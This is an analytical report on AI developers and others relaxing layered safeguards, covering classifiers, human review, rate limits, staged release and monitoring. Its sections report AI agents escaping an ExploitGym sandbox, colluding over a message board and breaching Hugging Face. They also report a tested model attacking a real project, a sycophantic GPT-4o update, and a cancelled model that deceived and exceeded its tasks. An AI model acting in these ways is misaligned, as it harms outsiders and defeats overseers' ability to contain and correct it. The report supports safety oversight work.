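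Some customers keep human approval where mistakes would be serious. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks every action by hand when working on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, does not let auto mode approve messages to other people. Developers can also review the finished code, but that won't reveal a leaked password or a deleted database. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers kept logs of agents' actions or audited them.

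The remaining prompts keep changing. On November 3, 2026, Claude Code began asking for approval before sending a user's account email address over the network, according to release notes from Anthropic (2026). Six days later, Anthropic narrowed this check to one kind of shell command, which Claude Code now refuses outright, so that other commands would no longer stop for approval. The same release ended permission prompts for actions taken by add-ons called mods, even where a user's rules required a prompt. Rules that forbid an action still apply. Other releases from those weeks added prompts, for example before Claude edits its copy of an organization's settings.

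### Meta's risk reviews

Anthropic published a comparison of the old check with the new one, but Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, made a broader change with much less public evidence. For years, staff had reviewed new features for risks to privacy and children and for the risk of spreading harmful content, and product teams needed their approval before launch. Citing internal documents, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments.

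Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements for launch. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. People no longer review projects by default, but they do if a project raises new risks or the team asks for their help.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that human experts would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it audits the automated decisions. This is a sensible use of scarce reviewers if Meta can reliably tell which decisions are low-risk. But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. A former Meta executive told NPR that faster launches with less scrutiny would create higher risks.

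The sorting depends heavily on what the product team reports. A team that overlooks a risk will probably leave it out of the questionnaire, and the AI system and a human reviewer may then both miss it. Their failures are correlated because both checks rely on the same answers. Auditing a random sample of launches could expose the problem if the auditors look beyond the questionnaire. The 90% figure is not enough to judge the sorting, because the remaining 10% of projects might carry most of the risk or very little of it.

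In October 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organization. According to an internal memo, the company needed fewer people in some roles because it had replaced many manual reviews with automated controls. The cuts make the change harder to reverse, because Meta would have to rebuild the expertise if the automated controls proved inadequate.

### The GPT-4o update

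Human review can also fail while still in place if decision makers give it too little weight. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began a rollback three days later and explained the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

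Before releasing an update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, had experts talk to the model, and compared the new version with the old one among a small group of users. The evaluations looked good and the users seemed to like the update, but some of the expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no evaluation that measured it before launch. OpenAI gave the favorable results more weight than the testers' vague objection and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

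The favorable results were less independent than they appeared. Training for the update had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The user trial then relied on a similar measure, whether people liked the result. Flattery can raise both scores, so the trial was poorly suited to catching a fault that the ratings had encouraged. The experts were using a different kind of evidence, so their unease was valuable even though it was vague.

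OpenAI also found that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. Together they may have made the model sycophantic. Similarly, four teams can each make a modest change to a stack of safeguards and together weaken it badly.

Hindsight makes the testers' warning look clearer than it was. If experts feel uneasy about most new models, a company that stopped for every such comment would release very little, and OpenAI did not say how often earlier warnings had been false alarms. Still, delaying the update for further testing would have done little harm compared with releasing it to everyone.

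OpenAI announced that it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the metrics looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add evaluations for sycophancy, and let some users try new versions early and give feedback. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI publishes new evaluations, but they will find it harder to tell whether an expert's unease can now stop a launch, because a model held back for that reason may never become public.

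## Classifiers and monitoring: relaxed in products, switched off in tests

Automated safeguards don't get tired as human reviewers do, but they cost money and annoy customers every day they run. Developers have relaxed them in products for those reasons, and have switched them off in tests to find out what a model can do without them. In July 2026, one such test ended in a break-in at another company.

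### What a classifier costs

A classifier uses computing power, delays answers and blocks some harmless requests. The developer can measure the first two drawbacks, and customers complain about the third. As with human review, the benefit is much harder to see.

Anthropic measured two of these drawbacks in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on classifiers that it trains from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude's users, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. Both increases were the smallest among the systems Anthropic compared.

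Suppose the company with the four-layer stack spends $100 million a year on running its model. Its classifier costs 23.7% of that, or $23.7 million. While the other three layers are in place, the classifier prevents 90 successful attempts a year. At the rate assumed earlier, that is 0.9 serious incidents, so preventing each one costs about $26 million. Once the company has dropped its rate limits and human review, the same classifier prevents nine serious incidents a year, at $2.6 million each. A manager willing to pay $10 million to prevent an incident would drop the classifier while all four layers were in place, but would want it back once those two were gone.

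If the classifier added only 1% to computing costs, each prevented incident would cost about $1.1 million with the full stack in place and $110,000 without the other two layers. The manager would keep the classifier in both cases, so undervaluing it would no longer lead to the wrong decision.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes how the company reduced the computing its classifiers use. A simple detector called a linear probe checks every exchange while the model is writing, and a larger classifier handles the second stage. This uses less computing because the larger classifier rarely runs. If it needed a quarter as much computing as the model but examined only 2% of exchanges, it would add an average of 0.5% to the model's computing. Claude Code's auto mode also uses two stages.

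A two-stage system can lose some protection because a dangerous exchange that the first stage misses may never reach the second. But in Anthropic's tests, the new system used the least computing power and was the most robust of those compared. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that got answers to all eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

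The new system refused 0.05% of real traffic. Anthropic measured its computing overhead as 3.5% relative to the previous generation of classifiers, so the figure isn't comparable with the earlier 23.7%. The papers also measured refusals slightly differently, with the 2025 paper reporting the increase in refusals and the 2026 paper reporting the share of requests refused.

A classifier that refuses only 0.05% of requests still refuses 500 in every million. If ten requests in a million are dangerous, at least 490 of those refusals are mistakes. Someone who reads a sample of blocked requests will conclude that the classifier is nearly always wrong, although it may be stopping every dangerous request.

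Safeguards can also mistakenly block people who are responding to an attack. According to the security company ThreatDown, Hugging Face's staff tried to use a commercial AI model to analyze the logs of the July 2026 attack on their systems. The model's safeguards blocked the work because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model, which it could run on its own computers. A developer has a good reason to narrow its cybersecurity classifier so that it stops blocking defenders, but the narrower version may no longer stop attackers.

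### Self-harm rules in ChatGPT

A developer can also relax a safeguard by changing the rule it enforces. OpenAI has done this for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and has published successive versions of its rules.

Guidelines from July 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promoted or depicted self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It instructed the model to give people with mental health problems space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and not change the subject or end the conversation. It still prohibited encouraging or enabling self-harm. A February 2025 revision placed self-harm under a heading about taking extra care in risky situations rather than among its categories of prohibited content.

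One argument for these changes is that a flat refusal may leave a person in crisis without help and may not prevent much harm. But refusing is simpler than supporting someone safely through a long conversation, which requires good judgment at every step. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. The newer rule therefore relied more on the model in conversations where its safety training was weakest.

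Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, in *Raine v. OpenAI*, and amended their complaint in October. They allege that OpenAI weakened its self-harm rules to keep users engaged and rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. They also allege that the company's automated moderation flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

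The wording of the rules is public, but the parties dispute OpenAI's motives and whether the changes contributed to Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied responsibility. It said that Adam had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

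Both accounts may be partly true, since ChatGPT could have urged Adam to seek help many times and still failed him at other times. If the allegation about the flagged messages is correct, the classifier detected the danger, but the system had no response to its warnings. A classifier can't prevent harm if its warnings don't lead to any action, even if it rarely misses a dangerous message.

OpenAI restricted ChatGPT's behavior after the lawsuit, then announced that it would relax the restrictions. On October 14, 2025, CEO Sam Altman wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. He wrote that OpenAI could now safely relax the restrictions in most cases because it had mitigated the serious problems and had new tools. The next day he added that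 OpenAI was not loosening any policies related to mental health, and that it would treat users in crisis differently from others.

Altman argued that better tools could now identify which users needed the restrictions, not that the restrictions had been useless. Applying them only to those users is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, but it depends on how well the tools work, and he gave no figures in his post.

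OpenAI published figures two weeks later. On difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in their conversations, which is about 1.2 million people if ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. The test conversations were deliberately hard, so the 9% failure rate does not apply to all of those people. But OpenAI measured the updated model, not the restrictions it was supposed to replace, so the figures could not show whether relaxing the restrictions was safe.

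### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke out of a test called ExploitGym in July 2026 and entered Hugging Face's systems. The test has 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. A model that refused the tasks would score badly whatever its abilities, so OpenAI had deliberately left its classifiers off and reduced the models' refusals, as it explained when it first disclosed the incident (OpenAI, 2026).

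OpenAI's August technical report and an accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), show that other layers were also missing.

| Layer | State during the test | Apparent reason | OpenAI's later estimate of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of cyberattacks | Reduced | To measure full ability | None given |
| Cybersecurity classifiers | Off | To measure full ability | Would have flagged the high-risk responses |
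| Product instructions and controls | Replaced by lighter research versions | Usual practice for research models | Could cut attacks on outside infrastructure more than 100-fold |
| Automatic review of risky actions | Not applied | Used in products, not in this test | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Not running | Other work had priority | Current version would have alerted staff over a day before the breach |
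| Sandbox | On | Expected to contain the agents | Failed |

Only the first two rows follow directly from the purpose of the test. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts staff does not lower the agent's score. This layer was missing because OpenAI had never extended it to these tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work.

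OpenAI therefore relied on the sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the agents away from other systems. It had tested the sandbox and given it no direct connection to the internet. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them reach an internal service that could download packages from outside. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in that service.

OpenAI has not said that anyone thought the sandbox made monitoring redundant. That belief could explain the choice of priorities, since a test looks less risky if containment seems secure. A simpler possible explanation is that monitoring was expensive and other work came first.

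Relying on one layer was dangerous because there were so many agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that outside investigators found about 1,200 agents communicating through an improvised message board, 700 of which joined the attack. If 1,200 agents each had an independent one in a thousand chance of escaping, the chance of at least one escape would be about 70%. These agents also shared what they learned, so one agent's success made escape easier for the others.

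OpenAI found that training had weakened another possible layer, the agents' own restraint. In one training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task, and some earned rewards for it.

### How OpenAI handled the warnings

The sandbox had failed before. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

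OpenAI's report does not explain that advice. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so an alert that would be alarming elsewhere may have seemed normal. But the responders had found a real problem. The agents were supposed to work separately inside a closed environment, and they were instead working together and reaching outside it.

On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the package service. Responders discovered the next day that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw it knew about and rebuilt the service. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7, still without chain-of-thought monitoring. The agents regained internet access on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13.

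Restarting the tests is harder to defend than the decision on June 27. When OpenAI restarted them, it knew that agents had taken over a service inside the sandbox, the one layer containment depended on. It fixed a particular flaw in that layer and added no other layers, even though the agents had already shown that they could find new flaws.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. The team in May and the responders in June had both seen it. This is close to what Vaughan called structural secrecy. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in the accompanying post that they "should have."

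Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected its data. A new alert on July 19 led OpenAI to discover its agents' role. Forlini concluded that OpenAI's monitoring had been inadequate. Forlini also noted that OpenAI had asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only July 7 to July 13. The public account of the decisions in May and June therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

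### What the missing layers would have caught

OpenAI's estimates suggest that its product safeguards would have prevented much of this. The claim about classifiers is the least informative because ExploitGym requires attacks. A classifier that blocks attacks would also have flagged agents that did exactly what the test required, preventing the test along with the incident.

The result for product instructions and controls is more useful. These are meant to keep an agent within its task and should not hide its skill at attacking the intended target, so OpenAI could probably have kept some version of them in place. But OpenAI describes its experiments as preliminary, and its statement that attacks on outside infrastructure "can" fall more than 100-fold does not give the typical reduction.

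Automatic review might also have been compatible with the test. In OpenAI's products, a second model checks actions that need special permission before the agent takes them, and blocks the risky ones or refers them to the user. A reviewer given the limits of the test could have allowed attacks on the target and blocked all others. OpenAI ran its reviewer on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record, although agents might have behaved differently if a reviewer had been blocking them.

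The estimate for chain-of-thought monitoring is for the system OpenAI was running in August, not the one it had in July. For its investigation, OpenAI had also used hindsight to make its monitors better at recognizing this kind of behavior. A monitor that does well on an incident its developers have studied may do worse on the next one. The August system would have given staff more than a day to act, but the June 27 alert had given them two weeks.

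These estimates all come from OpenAI, which sells products with the same safeguards and did not estimate how often the layers would have failed together. Still, several layers would probably have helped without spoiling the measurement.

### Testing with safeguards off

Developers have good reasons to test models without safeguards. If a protected model scores badly on a hacking test, the developer can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or the safeguards worked. The developer needs to know because safeguards sometimes fail, and anyone who stole the model could run it without them. Developers also can't measure how much a single layer helps without removing it.

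A test run with refusals and classifiers switched off has two fewer layers of protection than the product. The tester must replace them with safeguards that don't depend on the model's cooperation. The test environment may need stronger containment than the product, because the model being tested is more dangerous than the one customers use.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a test with less containment than OpenAI's, which had relied on a barrier that failed. In July 2026, the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off, so much of the protection for outsiders depended on the model's own judgment. The model took hostile action against a real software project and its maintainer, though the institute says no harm resulted.

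That judgment proved unreliable. The institute replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often, though when asked separately, it often said attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their restraint in the replay may not carry over to situations they believe are real.

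Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta also found that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. Another Axios article, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), noted growing evidence that leading models can plan and carry out attacks, especially when developers lower their safeguards. That several organizations made the same mistake within months suggests that testers were used to models that could not escape, and kept the old precautions as the models improved.

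The two July tests suggest what the replacement protection should include. Network isolation should use two controls that share no software, so that one flaw can't defeat both. Safeguards that only observe should stay on, since they don't affect the score. If a test needs websites, the tester can often supply copies. Someone must have the authority to stop the test, and instructions to do so when agents leave their assigned environment, even if the reason is unclear. Any suspension of safeguards should have an end date.

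A written plan would make missing safeguards easier to notice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. The same practice would suit capability tests. If OpenAI had listed each safeguard that ExploitGym would run without, and the reason, the lack of chain-of-thought monitoring would have been hard to justify.

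### What OpenAI restored

On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, and by July 25 it had stopped all work with the main model in the incident. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It strengthened the other layers but did not commit to running its cybersecurity classifiers during capability tests, which would have defeated the purpose of the tests.

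OpenAI now requires high-risk work to run inside virtual machines with two layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the wider computing cluster. It is also building tools that continually attack its own research environment to check that the barriers hold. It observed that accidental gaps often come from "the combination of several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks," as in the example of the four teams.

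The company required chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or tests. After deciding on August 7 that Astra might have critical cybersecurity abilities, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

The response to alerts changed too. When a monitor flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, before this rule, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. If false alarms are common, the rule will often interrupt work, and staff may feel pressure to dismiss alerts quickly.

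Monitoring also uses computing power when nothing goes wrong. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% as much as the work being monitored, though this varies widely between kinds of work. That is similar to the overhead of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, and it will be tempting to cut once the memory of the incident fades. The new system should limit this overhead because detectors that read the model's internal activity check every step, and automated investigators, which use more computing power, examine only what the detectors flag.

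Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, reported that a three-week outside test had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on July 21. OpenAI has since extended that monitoring. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published in late October 2026, describes four automated stages followed by a human response. In November, EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported that OpenAI now monitored all internal model use involving tools, and had acknowledged that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. That article was based on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

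Monitors may become less effective even as their coverage widens. OpenAI's safety documentation for Astra, quoted by Gizmodo, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models." A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may therefore miss more when OpenAI replaces the model, even if the monitor stays the same. The detectors that read internal activity do not depend on written reasoning, so they may be less affected, but OpenAI can find out only by measuring every stage again on each new model.

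## Rate limits, restricted access and staged rollout

Rate limits, restricted access and staged rollout limit how much harm can occur before somebody notices a problem and fixes it. They work without recognizing harmful content, which classifiers and monitors must do. For example, a cap of 50 requests an hour applies equally to requests for poems and requests for help with cyberattacks. This makes them most useful against failures that the other layers miss. They also restrict customers and reduce revenue, so a developer that trusts its filters has an obvious reason to relax them.

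### Calculating exposure

The use that builds up before a developer fixes a flaw is roughly:

exposure = users × uses per user per day × days until the fix

The expected number of harmful uses is exposure multiplied by the share of uses that go wrong. Restricted access and staged rollout reduce exposure by limiting the number of users, rate limits by capping how much each user can do, and monitoring by shortening the time until a problem is fixed.

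OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) says the company opened its image generator DALL-E 2 to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in March 2022. By September it had over 1.5 million users, who made more than 2 million images a day. In early November, OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reported more than 3 million users and 4 million images a day. The average user made about 1.3 images a day on both dates, so the increase in daily images came from letting more people in.

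Suppose a gap in the filters let through one forbidden image in every 100,000, and OpenAI took ten days to find and close it. With the same filters, users would make 200 forbidden images in that time at September's rate and 400 at November's. The original 200 users, making images at the same average rate per person, would make 0.03 on average. To keep November's number that low, OpenAI would have had to find and close the gap in about a minute.

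If the company in the four-layer example gained ten times as many users, it might face 100,000 harmful attempts a year, and 100 would succeed instead of 10. Testing the filters would not reveal this increase, because their miss rates would stay the same.

The formula treats the time until the fix as given, but people often discover a flaw because it has done harm. Suppose users report one forbidden image in ten, and OpenAI needs two days after the first report to close the gap. On average, users will make ten forbidden images before anyone reports one, however many users there are. The speed of release affects only how many more forbidden images they make in the following two days.

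| Size of the gap | Forbidden images with 200 users | Forbidden images with 3 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 image in 100 | 15, in about six days | About 80,000, in two days |
| 1 image in 100,000 | 10, in about ten years | 90, in just over two days |

A small first stage greatly limits the harm from common flaws but is nearly useless for finding rare ones, so developers need several stages, each much larger than the one before.

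Rate limits restrict how many attempts a single attacker can make before being banned. If each attempt at a jailbreak has an independent 1% chance of working and the developer takes a day to ban the account, the attacker has an 18% chance of success with a limit of 20 attempts a day, and more than a 99% chance with a limit of 500.

There are few documented cases of an AI developer removing a rate limit that it had set for safety. The clearest may be from February 2023, when Microsoft capped conversations with its new Bing chatbot at five turns and each user at 50 turns a day, after long conversations led the chatbot to make threats and declarations of love. Within a week Microsoft had raised the caps to six and 60, and it later raised them further. Other removals may have gone undocumented, because most rate limits also ration computing power, so a company can present a higher limit as a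 benefit to customers without mentioning what the old one did for safety.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and DALL-E 2

The history of restricted releases is much better documented. When OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a small version because it feared malicious uses of the full model, such as fake news. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then it had studied misuse with outside researchers, built a tool to detect the model's text, and found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the smaller versions. That last finding covered only a short period and weaker models, but OpenAI had other evidence too.

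OpenAI later concluded that it had been too careful with GPT-2. In a 2025 account of its approach to safety, quoted in Fortune (2025), it said the release had treated the systems of the time with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power." It explained that people who expected human-level AI to arrive suddenly had seen such caution as practice for that moment. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the release, accused the company of rewriting its history. He argued that releasing GPT-2 in steps was the same gradual approach OpenAI now recommends, and that the caution was reasonable given what people knew in 2019.

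Brundage's argument is stronger on whether the decision itself was sound. A precaution taken before an uneventful release will look unnecessary afterwards whether or not the danger was real. OpenAI's view still has some merit as a lesson for later models, since GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless and a company can't delay every product for nine months.

GPT-2 was also a special case because OpenAI published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Once people have the weights, the developer can't limit their use, withdraw the model or fix existing copies. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reported that CEO Sam Altman gave this reason in July 2025 for delaying another open-weight model for extra safety tests.

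OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights and let developers use the model through its own servers. Developers joined a waiting list and OpenAI vetted them manually, according to ITPro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available*. OpenAI ended the waitlist in November 2021 and wrote that progress with safeguards had made this possible (OpenAI, 2021). It cited models that followed instructions better, more truthful question-answering, a free content filter, reviews of applications before they went live, and monitoring for misuse.

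OpenAI replaced the waitlist with other safeguards. It no longer vetted developers before they could experiment, but it still checked what they built. The new safeguards had gaps. OpenAI was still testing filters for specific kinds of content, and it banned adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful material from acceptable material. It gave no miss rates for the filter or the monitoring. However, ending the waitlist may have increased exposure less than the announcement suggests, because the waitlist had controlled who could use GPT-3 more than how much they used it. VentureBeat reported that tens of thousands of developers were already using the model that March, in more than 300 apps that produced 4.5 billion words a day.

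OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 in larger steps. After the first 200 users, it admitted 1,000 a week, then more than a million over the summer, and it ended the waitlist in September 2022. It justified this by saying that experience with these users had helped it strengthen its filters against sexual, violent and other forbidden images and develop new ways to detect misuse. This is the best of the three justifications, because OpenAI had used the restriction to improve the layers that would remain. But daily use then doubled in about five weeks, so the filters would have had to miss forbidden images at half the previous rate to keep the total from rising.

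### Shorter testing before release

Before a rollout begins, staff and outside experts test the model while customers have no access to it. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut this testing from months to days. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, which was released in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. Some testers of OpenAI's upcoming o3 model had less than a week. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automation and other improvements had made its tests more efficient, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

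OpenAI was in effect arguing that the extra months had become redundant, while its critics thought it was rushing, and both could be right. If testers are equally likely to find a certain flaw on any day and need 60 days on average, they have a 95% chance of finding it in six months and an 11% chance in a week. To do as well in a week, the new process would have to find flaws about 26 times as fast.

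Automated tests can probably do that for dangers the developer already knows how to test for, since a program can send thousands of prompts an hour, but they are much less likely to do it for dangers nobody has thought of. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, released about two weeks after the newspaper's report, passed its automated evaluations for that reason.

Shorter testing need not break any rule. Whether particular releases violated a company's own safety framework is a separate dispute.

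### Restricted releases in 2026

OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that concern about the model's cybersecurity abilities led the company to expand its safety testing that August and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI first released the model to a limited set of organizations on September 3, with paying customers due to get access "in the coming days," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

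Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explained that OpenAI started with businesses to let them address vulnerabilities. Such a head start protects people even if the model itself has no flaws, because defenders can repair their systems before attackers get access to it. A few days is very little time for that, though. OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions more tightly and for longer, offering them at first only to a small group of testers.

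OpenAI also planned from the start to relax the safeguards, because it expected them to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run. This is a reasonable way to release a dangerous model if the company waits for evidence before relaxing each safeguard.

Later that month, on September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it had canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Not releasing a model at all is the strictest form of restricted access. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond its assigned task without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) noted that the model's expected strength was handling tasks without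 human help. A tendency to exceed instructions is especially dangerous in such a model because nobody may be watching.

The cancellation is good evidence that safety concerns can still stop a launch at OpenAI, even one only weeks away. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens, since OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Withholding a model from customers also doesn't remove the risks of using it inside the company, and Jain acknowledged that internal use must be safe too.

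By November, OpenAI was releasing its general models and its specialized cybersecurity models differently. On November 5, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model for finding exploitable vulnerabilities, with access through a program for trusted defenders. On November 17, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* called its new frontier model. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the model reached ChatGPT Work, the Codex coding tool and outside developers at the same time. The previous Astra had gone to selected organizations first.

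One argument for the faster release is that OpenAI had by then seen more than two months of use of a similar model. But a new model can have new flaws, and GPT-6.2 Astra was also cheaper to use, scoring higher than its predecessor on one test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. Companies rarely set high prices for safety, but high prices limit use much as rate limits do, so a price cut can also increase exposure.

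OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after canceling GPT-6.1. If it published both models' results on the same deception tests, outsiders could judge whether the newer model had improved on the older one or OpenAI had lowered its standard for release.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Release decisions at AI developers have seldom had a full independent investigation, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, conducted one into a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving test car. On the evening of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo controlled by Uber's software struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

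The car could have had four protections against such a crash: Volvo's factory safety systems, emergency braking by Uber's software, the operator in the driver's seat and a second operator beside her. Uber had weakened or removed three of them, and restored all three after the crash.

| Layer | Uber's change | Uber's reason | When testing resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking | Off whenever Uber's software was driving | The two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes could not rank competing commands | On |
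| Emergency braking by Uber's software | Delayed for one second; no hard braking if it could not prevent the crash | False alarms could cause extreme maneuvers | No delay; hard braking even if it only made a crash less severe |
| Second operator | Removed in September–October 2017 | A tablet made the work simpler, and Uber could run more cars | Restored |

The second operator was the only safeguard removed because it seemed unnecessary. That person mainly recorded unusual events on a laptop, and the new tablet let the driver do this instead. But a second person could also spot hazards, and their presence reminded the driver to pay attention. The tablet replaced only the note-taking, and it gave the driver a reason to look away from the road. The same staff could also now run twice as many cars, so exposure could rise just as each car lost a safeguard.

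Uber's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. It recognized the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then the one-second delay began. The delay was partly meant to let the operator take over, but the software did not alert the operator when it started. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and did not look up until about a second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

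The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its factory braking prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

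The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

The NTSB concluded that Uber had increased the risk by disabling Volvo's systems without fully replacing what they could do. It wrote that the effect of removing one layer depends on "the existence and capability of other layers of safety redundancy," and Uber had been weakening those other layers too.

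This left the car heavily dependent on one person's attention. People are poor at monitoring automation, and they tend to get worse as it becomes more reliable, much as users do when most of the AI agent commands they approve are harmless. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely checked the video. Even so, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It fired nine and retrained the others, but still went ahead with one operator per car.

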